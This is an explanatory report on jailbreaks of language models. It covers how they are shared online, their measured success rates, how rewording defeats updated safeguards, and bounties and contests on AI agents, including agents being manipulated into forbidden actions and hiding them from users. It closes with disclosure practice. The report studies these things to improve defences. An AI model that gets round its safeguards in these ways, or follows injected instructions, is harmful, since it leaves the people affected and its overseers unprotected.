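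Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and the comments under their posts were often about whether the prompt worked. Another 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its GPT-3.5 prompts to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

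One skilled contributor can supply jailbreaks to many people who couldn't have written one themselves. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. They couldn't count how many of the other members copied a prompt, or how many people read the forum without joining.

Shen and colleagues didn't ask people why they took part, but their data offer some clues. One reply from a tested model suggests that a popular prompt on the website FlowGPT was meant for erotic chat. Other prompts told the model to swear in every sentence. People who see refusals as censorship, like some members of r/LocalLLaMA, may think a jailbreak fixes the model. Reputation is another likely motive, since a public post earns its author credit that a private report to a company doesn't. People can have any of these motives without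 wanting to hurt anybody, but someone who does want to can copy the same prompts.

### How well did the jailbreaks work?

Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which gave 107,250 test cases, and ran all of them on six models. An answer counted as a success if it answered the question. A general description of the subject didn't count when the question asked for specific steps.

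On average, the jailbreak prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Prompts that people had written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models, where the best ones succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time.

The averages make the jailbreaks look more powerful than they were, because the models answered many of the prohibited questions anyway. With no jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them, including 97% of those on political lobbying. Jailbreaks lowered the lobbying figure to 90%, because some of them confused the model or changed its role so that it refused. Questions about illegal activity are a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of them without a jailbreak. It answered 52% with an average jailbreak and all of them with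 the best one.

Dolly, an early open-weight model, answered 86% of all the questions without a jailbreak and 87% with one. Its users hardly needed the forums.

### Did the fixes work?

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families, to see whether less popular jailbreaks fared differently.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Prompts from the largest families: average (best) | Prompts from smaller families: average (best) |
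|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% (99.8%) | 64.4% (100%) |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% (99.7%) | 61.4% (100%) |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% (47.7%) | 16.2% (86.7%) |

The June version made almost no difference, although the oldest large family had been public since January. The November version was a real improvement. About 71% of the prompts from the largest families, including those that had worked best before, now succeeded less than 10% of the time.

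OpenAI hadn't explained the change, but Shen and colleagues inferred from their results that it had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The model still answered as many prohibited questions as before when users asked them plainly, but it refused to add one and one if the request came with a known jailbreak. By then, users who pasted in a typical old jailbreak were less likely to get an answer to a prohibited question than users who simply asked it.

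Rewording got some of these jailbreaks past the new safeguard. Changing 1% of the words in the most effective prompts raised the best success rate only from 47.7% to 51.7%, but changing 5% raised it to 77.8% and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. The typical prompt recovered less, and no method of rewording brought the average success rate above 39%, far below the original 68.5%. The update therefore still stopped many casual users who pasted in an old prompt, but it was a small obstacle for someone prepared to experiment, because beating a prompt's previous success rate took fewer than ten rewordings on average.

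Three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of them came from Discord. Three prompts are too few to show that private sharing protected them, but less popular jailbreaks are harder for a developer to find.

Shen and colleagues tried three off-the-shelf filters on the March version, and they did little to reduce jailbreaks' average success rate. OpenAI's, the best of them, cut it by nine percentage points, and the other two cut it by three points or less. OpenAI's filter did much better against the most effective prompt, cutting its success rate by 43 points.

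Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, the research group LMSYS and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, although they also mention that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. A company may act on a report without replying, but OpenAI's update could also have drawn on the same public posts, so without a reply the finder can't tell whether a private report achieved anything.

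### Do public jailbreaks work on newer models?

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 different prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. About 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and the rest from security forums. They made 71 altered versions of each prompt and tried them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Only 2.0% of the attempts produced clearly harmful material. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones, but the Claude 4 models did worse than earlier Claude models, so safeguards didn't improve with every release.

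Better safeguards probably explain only part of the fall from 68.5% to 2.0%. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the most successful families in their original wording, whereas many of the 71 alterations could have made a working prompt fail. Gasmi and colleagues also classed 44.9% of the replies as neutral, meaning that they complied partially or were ambiguous. If some of these replies contained useful help, the true success rate was higher than 2.0%.

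An attacker can also choose among models. Gasmi and colleagues report success rates of 11% to 17% in a separate analysis with exactly one ninth as many tests. They don't explain the difference, but the numbers would make sense if this analysis counted an attack as successful when it worked on any of the nine models. A public jailbreak that fails on most services may still be useful if one service has weaker safeguards.

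The researchers found no high-risk jailbreaks in the public communities, and suggest that people keep the most serious ones in private or criminal circles. This is plausible, but their result is weak evidence for it. They scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for its potential harm, sophistication and popularity, and counted anything above 66 as high-risk. The highest score was 47. Their original scale had put everything from 40 up in the top category, but they changed it after finding that prompts scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring just below that range. Their finding of no high-risk jailbreaks therefore depended partly on the cutoff they chose.

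The prompts came from English-language public channels at a single point in time. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would show how quickly developers respond, but this study didn't include those retests.

The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks from outside researchers and tries them on new models. In *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, it reported that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7 but only 11 on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The company sells protection against jailbreaks, so it has a reason to stress that some still work, but it credited Anthropic with the improvement.

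### Do developers learn from public posts?

AI developers seem to use publicly shared jailbreaks to improve their safeguards, though the evidence doesn't show how much they rely on them. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard blocked jailbreaks that had been circulating for months and were easiest to find on public forums. But it also blocked many prompts from smaller families of jailbreaks. OpenAI may have collected a wide range of posts, or trained the safeguard on its own users' conversations, which would have included many of the same prompts.

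Public posts can help build defences. Piet and colleagues used prompts from one of these websites to study how detectors go out of date, and Shen and colleagues published their own collection so that developers and researchers could test models against it, though attackers can download it too. By the time it was published, most of its popular prompts worked poorly on the latest GPT-3.5, so publishing them probably helped defenders of that model more than attackers. The balance was less favourable to defenders of models whose developers hadn't updated them.

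A company may know about a jailbreak and still not fix it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's complaint about this. In July, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency response team described seven jailbreaks for large language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher also said Anthropic hadn't replied to emails about it.

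This is one person's account of one jailbreak. Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak and a later update undone the fix, or "resolved" may have meant only that staff had closed the report. Either way, outsiders couldn't tell from the label whether users were protected. Retesting old jailbreaks after every update would catch both problems, and takes little work once somebody has written the test.

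### Resale and harm

People can also turn a free jailbreak into a product. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public models. They also saw users on the open web combine a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a ready-made service, while forums increasingly served as places to advertise.

Even copying a public jailbreak prompt takes some effort. People who buy jailbroken access from a seller don't need to find a jailbreak, test it or replace it when it stops working. The seller does that work, using new jailbreaks that are free on public forums. But if the service runs on a hosted model, the developer can cut off every buyer at once by suspending the seller's account.

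Such services show that criminals want jailbroken models, but not how much harm they do with them. Shen and colleagues measured whether models answered, and Gasmi and colleagues measured whether the answers looked harmful. Neither group traced a jailbreak from a public post to a victim. Even a detailed answer may be wrong or add little to what a search engine provides. For example, the seven jailbreaks in iGuRu.gr's account produced recipes for Molotov cocktails, which are easy to find elsewhere. The jailbreaks also produced advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant, where equipment and material are likely to be bigger obstacles than instructions.

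Developers are in the best position to trace harm to a public post. People who copy a jailbreak submit nearly the same text, so a developer could search its records for that text and count the accounts that tried it. It could then compare the date of the first misuse with the dates of the post and the fix. Linking a jailbreak to a crime would also require evidence of what the person did with the answer and whether they could have committed the crime without it.

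### Pliny's claims

The best-known public jailbreaker posts on X under the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models and offered $500,000 in a challenge for researchers who found new risks. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), Pliny announced a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it to OpenAI. Pliny claimed the jailbreak had produced material on methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware.

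OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss resisted jailbreaks about as well as its hosted model o4-mini on standard tests. If Pliny's claim was accurate, those tests were a poor guide to how long the safeguards would last against an experienced jailbreaker. But the post probably added little risk, because anyone with the weights could already remove the refusal training.

Publishing a jailbreak for a hosted model is more serious, because the developer could have fixed it first. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Pliny claimed to have got past its safeguards and obtained harmful material on hacking and chemistry, and later published the model's supposed system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the prompt was genuine. Anthropic said the examples didn't prove that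 anyone had defeated its core safeguards. Pliny's posts are separate from the US export controls of 12 June, which followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A jailbreaker can show success with a few answers that the model should have refused, but Anthropic was defending a narrower claim. Willison (2026) noted on 15 June that the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, the class of models that includes Fable 5. Pliny could have obtained some prohibited answers without disproving that. To determine how serious the bypass was, an independent tester would have to run it on a full set of dangerous requests and check whether the answers were correct and detailed enough to use.

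In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but, unlike before, withheld it so that companies could learn about it first. This was closer to coordinated disclosure, but it meant the public couldn't check the claim.

Testing of another model from 2026 makes such a claim plausible, though it doesn't establish that Pliny had found a universal jailbreak. In a post about OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced the institute's attacks and introduced measures against them, but that didn't rule out new attacks.

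## Do bug bounties and contests lead to fixes?

A bug bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to tell the developer instead of posting it. The best evidence that this works comes from Anthropic, which redesigned its safeguards over several rounds of paid testing. For most other programmes, outsiders can see how many attacks succeeded and how much the developer paid, but not how soon it fixed anything.

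### An invited bounty and an open challenge

Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Participants attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples that a language model generates from a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the results in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an AI grader found that it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

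In February 2025, Anthropic put a demo online for a week and let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Open challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated time spent | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over one week |
| Prizes offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
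| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Best result | No report answered all ten questions | Four entrants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The two tests used different systems, so their results don't show that an open crowd found what invited experts had missed. The prototype that the invited experts tested would have refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had developed a much less strict version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demo presumably used something close to it. Demo participants also had their answers graded immediately, while most invited testers got one round of feedback and one retry.

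The open challenge attracted nearly twice as many people, but they spent an average of about 11 hours each, compared with about 26 for the active testers in the bounty. According to Anthropic, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic added the prizes on the third day, so money and persistence may have mattered as much as the number of people.

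The invited testers found flaws, and nine of their 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions. But Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points without being very useful. When the grading required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions.

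One reported attack looked universal but depended on an ordinary programming error, which let the system keep sending text briefly after the classifier flagged it. Raymond's argument applies well to this kind of bug. Cunningham and colleagues later listed such errors among the programme's lessons, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it doesn't block what it flags.

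Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argued that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Their best tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. This is reassuring about novices, but Willison's objection holds for someone who already knows most of the steps and needs help with one or two.

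### What changed in later versions

The bounty continued with new versions of the classifiers. In May, Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack an unreleased version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for up to $25,000, then moved them to a continuing programme on Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues reported the results for four classifier designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one jailbreak got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

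| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, which checks requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% |
| One classifier that checks both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% |
| Final design, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% |

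The later designs look more secure, but the flaw counts are small. If the final design were only as secure as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would still find at most one flaw almost half the time. At the old design's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the designs protected different Claude models. But for the later rounds, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made flaws easier to find, so the falling rate is somewhat more convincing than the counts alone would make it.

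The new prizes also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. This directs effort towards the flaws that Anthropic considers most dangerous, but someone with a good partial jailbreak has less reason to report it.

It is harder to say how much of the redesign came from the bounty. After the open challenge, Anthropic said it would use the results in future versions, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* said the finds pointed to areas for Anthropic to re-examine. Some of the successful attacks in the challenge used weaknesses similar to those that led to the new design. But Anthropic also had testers from government institutes and its own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say who found which weakness first.

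The January 2026 paper also doesn't report how long the repairs took. It came out eleven months after the open challenge, but all four designs went into service at some point, so users may have had better protection well before then. During the challenge, Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone would be attacking the same system. The bounty has therefore produced detailed figures on how long people need to find a flaw, but none on how long Anthropic needs to fix one.

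### How capable is a jailbroken model?

The danger of an unfixed jailbreak depends partly on how well the model works while jailbroken. A complicated jailbreak can distract the model from the question. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. If every jailbreak reduced accuracy this much, attackers would get much less than the model's full abilities.

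In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models much less than that of weaker ones. They took 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, testers at the UK and US government AI institutes, and published papers. They then compared jailbroken Claude models' scores on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, with the same models' normal scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

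An old jailbreak that still works may therefore become more dangerous when the developer releases a better model. In this study, jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

These figures may overstate what an attacker would get, because choosing the right answer from a list is easier than carrying out a long project. Jailbreaks lowered the model's performance more on questions that needed careful reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agent task, where the model had to plan and carry out several steps itself, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. But agents are improving quickly, so this loss may shrink too.

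The study also contains some of the best evidence that Anthropic's safeguards now stop most known jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues combined each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests and checked whether the latest classifier blocked the exchange. For most jailbreaks, it blocked nearly every exchange. A few got through often, though several of those reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. They didn't compare the classifier with older ones, so the result doesn't prove that Anthropic fixed each flaw after someone reported it.

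The UK AI Security Institute's automated method produced one jailbreak that got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifier, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. The paid testers had found no universal jailbreak in the final design, but that did not show what a well-equipped specialist team could do. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore better evidence about attackers who resemble its participants than about a state agency.

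### Contests on AI agents

A public contest can attract far more people than an invitation-only bounty. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public contest to attack AI agents, with sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the participants shared $171,800 in prizes.

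Every model failed at every kind of task in the contest. Prompt injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Most models broke their rules on nearly all of the 44 tasks within 10 to 100 attempts per task. Two models that hadn't been in the contest were also vulnerable, though their developers had had little time to learn from it. The organisers planned to keep the benchmark private and update it through further contests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass it and attackers couldn't copy the attacks.

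*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* doesn't describe any fixes by the developers. Some of the models were still unreleased, so their developers had a chance to fix the flaws before release. To find out whether they did, someone would have to run the same attacks on the released versions and publish the results.

Gray Swan later ran a smaller contest on prompt injections that also had to stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rules favored attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The tasks and most of the models differed from the first contest's, so the lower success rates don't show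 that agents had become safer.

Attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate until the contest ended. In Rescorla's terms, the supply of flaws showed no sign of running out. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so one weakness could produce hundreds of slightly different successes, and the developers weren't repairing the models during the contest. A better measure of depletion would group attacks by their underlying weakness, as Herr and colleagues did when they matched reports of the same software bug, and then repeat the contest on the repaired models.

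### What do current programmes pay for?

When OpenAI started its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded flaws in how its models behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that such flaws are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since added separate programmes for some of these flaws, but it still offers far larger rewards for ordinary security bugs.

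| Programme | What it covers | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open to the public |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Prompt injection, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information and evasion of account checks | $7,500 | Open to applicants |
| OpenAI's biological bounties | Jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological material | Varies by campaign | Selected applicants |
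| Anthropic's classifier bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $35,000 in its later rounds | Invited testers |
| Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking | None announced at launch | Security researchers |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI had raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026, and typical rewards for medium to critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Most critical flaws can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and only exceptional ones can earn more. OpenAI also has engineers who use its own models to find vulnerabilities, and it announced the same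 month that it would bring in outside specialists to work alongside them. In the race model, outside finders add less when a company's own testers are likely to find the same flaws.

OpenAI (2026) launched the safety bounty in March for harms that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Tom Quinn, a journalist at Digit, reported a top reward of $7,500, less than a tenth of the maximum for security reports at the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain harms, such as biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take specific steps to fix them. This condition is sensible for a company that wants to act on reports, but it excludes flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix.

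Anthropic started its cyber-jailbreak programme in July 2026, after the US government temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Flaws in the company's ordinary software go to a separate bug bounty, which replaced its older reporting programme in May, according to Anthropic (2026).

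People who find flaws can't count on being allowed to publish them. OpenAI's biological bounties in 2025 required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, and Anthropic asked entrants in its open challenge to follow its disclosure policy. The announcements of OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak programme set no deadline for a fix and no date after which finders may publish. Without such dates, these programmes lack the pressure that a 90-day deadline puts on software companies. Neither company regularly publishes its fix times, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the lack of a deadline slows repairs.

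### When there are too many reports

Before anyone can fix a reported flaw, staff have to triage it, which means reproducing it, checking whether it is new and deciding how serious it is. AI has made this harder because people can now produce convincing reports in minutes. In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-written reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

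Having more people look for flaws can lead to fewer fixes if they send in many worthless reports. Suppose a team can check 40 reports a week and receives 40, ten of which describe real flaws. If 360 worthless reports are added, and the team can't tell which are real without checking, it will find an average of only one real flaw a week.

Invitation-only programmes avoid much of this problem by limiting who can submit. Anthropic said it kept its May 2025 round private so that it could give timely feedback. But an outsider with an unusual find, or one who writes in a language that the selected testers don't speak, may have nowhere to send it. Running a public programme alongside a private one lets outsiders submit reports while staff attend first to people with a good record.

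Programmes can also ask for better evidence. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug. This addresses Raymond's complaint that users without the source code report only symptoms. OpenAI's safety bounty requires that a prompt injection work at least half the time. The rule filters out many one-off oddities, but it also excludes some serious flaws. An injection that works 10% of the time would still compromise about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

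Automatic checking works well when the organiser can define success in advance. Participants in Gray Swan's second contest submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, far more than experts could have examined by hand. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI model judged whether the reply hid it from the user. Judging whether laboratory instructions are correct and dangerous is much harder to automate. In Anthropic's open challenge, the AI grader refused to grade about 1% of the submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Few final results would have changed, but in an ordinary bounty such a refusal could cause the organiser to miss a serious report.

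### Should other developers see the finds?

If an attack works on several companies' models, reporting it to one company under a confidentiality agreement leaves the other companies' users exposed. In Gray Swan's first contest, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too. In the second, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over between model families and worked on 21 of the 41 tasks.

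Peng and colleagues' results with their retrained classifier suggest that sharing even one example could help other developers a great deal. Small developers would probably benefit most, since they can't afford large bounties.

The case for secrecy is strongest for working exploits that have no fix yet. Anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt, and the study by Zhu and colleagues suggests such a prompt may unlock nearly all of a strong model's abilities. If a fix takes months, publishing the prompt after a few weeks would give casual misusers a jailbreak they couldn't have found themselves.

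Secrecy gives developers less time to fix a flaw if others are about to find it too. In Anthropic's open challenge, nobody succeeded for five days, and then all four successful entrants finished within two days of one another. They may have used different jailbreaks, and they were competing for the same prizes, so this doesn't show how often people rediscover the same flaw. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a jailbreak reported in confidence will stay unknown to others for long. Bounty operators could easily measure rediscovery by counting how often a tester reports a jailbreak that someone else has already reported.

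Gray Swan tried a compromise in its second contest. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the UK and US government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. This limits the risk to users of hosted services. However, the published attacks put Qwen's users at risk, and nobody can update their copies for them. The attacks that other companies most need to see also remain private.

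A participating company also doesn't receive the attacks on its competitors' hosted models, although some would probably work on its own. The argument for keeping exploits from the public is much weaker when applied to sharing them with other developers. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but sharing with a few large developers that have security teams adds little risk compared with posting openly, and those developers can protect hundreds of millions of people. Companies may have commercial reasons for hiding their weaknesses from competitors, but those reasons aren't about protecting users.

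Confidentiality also affects how urgent a flaw looks. The draft scale Anthropic published for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Exploits become more dangerous once many people have them. But a flaw rated low because only one person has reported it could suddenly become urgent, and by then the developer would have lost the time that secrecy was supposed to provide.

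Developers could keep a prompt confidential and still publish the dates of the report and the fix, along with the attack success rate before and after the fix. Outsiders could then check whether a bounty had led to a repair, and attackers would learn very little.

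## Does coordinated disclosure work for AI flaws?

Coordinated disclosure, or telling the developer before publishing, works reasonably well for AI flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs, but less well for jailbreaks and harmful answers. Many developers don't accept reports of these problems, companies have no shared way to rate them, and someone who finds one may have to contact a dozen firms separately. Researchers have designed better ways to report them, but by late 2026 these were still voluntary or unfinished.

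### From find to publication

Each step of coordinated disclosure is harder for an AI model than for conventional software. The finder of a software vulnerability usually demonstrates it, tells the vendor and agrees on a publication date. The vendor then rates it, writes a patch and publishes a notice with a number from the CVE catalogue, so that everyone can look up the same flaw.

| Step | Ordinary software | AI model |
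|---|---|---|
| Prove the flaw | One reliable demonstration is usually enough | The finder may need many trials, because answers vary |
| Tell the right people | The vendor or maintainer | Perhaps several developers, and companies that build on their models |
| Rate its severity | A widely used scoring system, CVSS | Each company's own criteria |
| Fix it | A patch that people can test against the bug | A change that may miss variations of the flaw |
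| Publish it | An entry in CVE | Several separate databases, with no common register |

Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argued that reports about machine learning must meet a statistical standard. If a model gives a prohibited answer 1% of the time, someone who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A screenshot of that answer looks the same as a screenshot of a jailbreak that works every time. If a developer tests a fix by trying the reported prompt 100 times and it always fails, the prompt's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and those attempts don't test other wordings.

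Developers also need to know which version of a model the finder used, and whether they used it on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box. The forms have between seven and 53 fields. Recipients said it was critical to know whether a finder had already gone public, but that question appears only on the forms of Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles software vulnerabilities that affect several vendors.

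Choosing a publication date is also harder when a flaw affects many developers. Suppose ten developers share a jailbreak, and each independently has a 90% chance of fixing it within 60 days. The chance that all ten finish in time is about 35%, so a finder who publishes on day 60 will probably expose some developer's users. But waiting for the slowest developer gives attackers longer to find the jailbreak themselves.

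### Which flaws do developers accept?

Coordinated disclosure can work only if the developer accepts the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the companies that build the models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

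The policies that mentioned AI flaws treated them very differently.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Model extraction costs the developer money, while jailbreaks usually harm people with no connection to the company. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense if a programme is meant to protect customers' accounts, but it leaves out anyone the user harms with the model's answer.

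These counts may make companies look less receptive than they are. Some exclude a flaw from their bounty but accept unpaid reports of it elsewhere. The policies also date from 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their newer programmes for safety flaws and cyber jailbreaks. Still, Piao and colleagues found that the policies concentrated on technical attacks, while most publicly reported AI incidents concerned unsafe content.

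Severity ratings are just as uneven. Piao and colleagues classed nine companies as active supporters of AI flaw reporting, and only four of those had a severity scale specifically for AI. Anthropic has since drafted one for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Without a common scale, two companies can reasonably give the same report different priorities.

### A trial run at DEF CON

In August 2024, the organisers of an event at the DEF CON hacking conference tested what happens when a developer accepts reports of almost any flaw. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which ran alongside a filter called WildGuard. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

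The organisers needed a definition of a flaw that would work for a system whose answers vary, so they wrote a model card, a document describing what the model should and shouldn't do, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. A report succeeded if it showed that OLMo didn't behave as the card claimed. A panel from Ai2 and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the problem was important, supported by the evidence and in contradiction with the card.

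The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Hackers are used to proving a bug with one working demonstration, so many submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. To keep people interested, it began paying $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. But participants could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, so the panel had stopped paying for them by the end of the first day.

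The organisers' own set-up caused part of the trouble. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the request. This made jailbreaks easier than the panel had expected, and the panel noticed only while working through the reports. Like Raymond's users without source code, participants couldn't see how WildGuard and OLMo were connected, so they couldn't have identified the cause.

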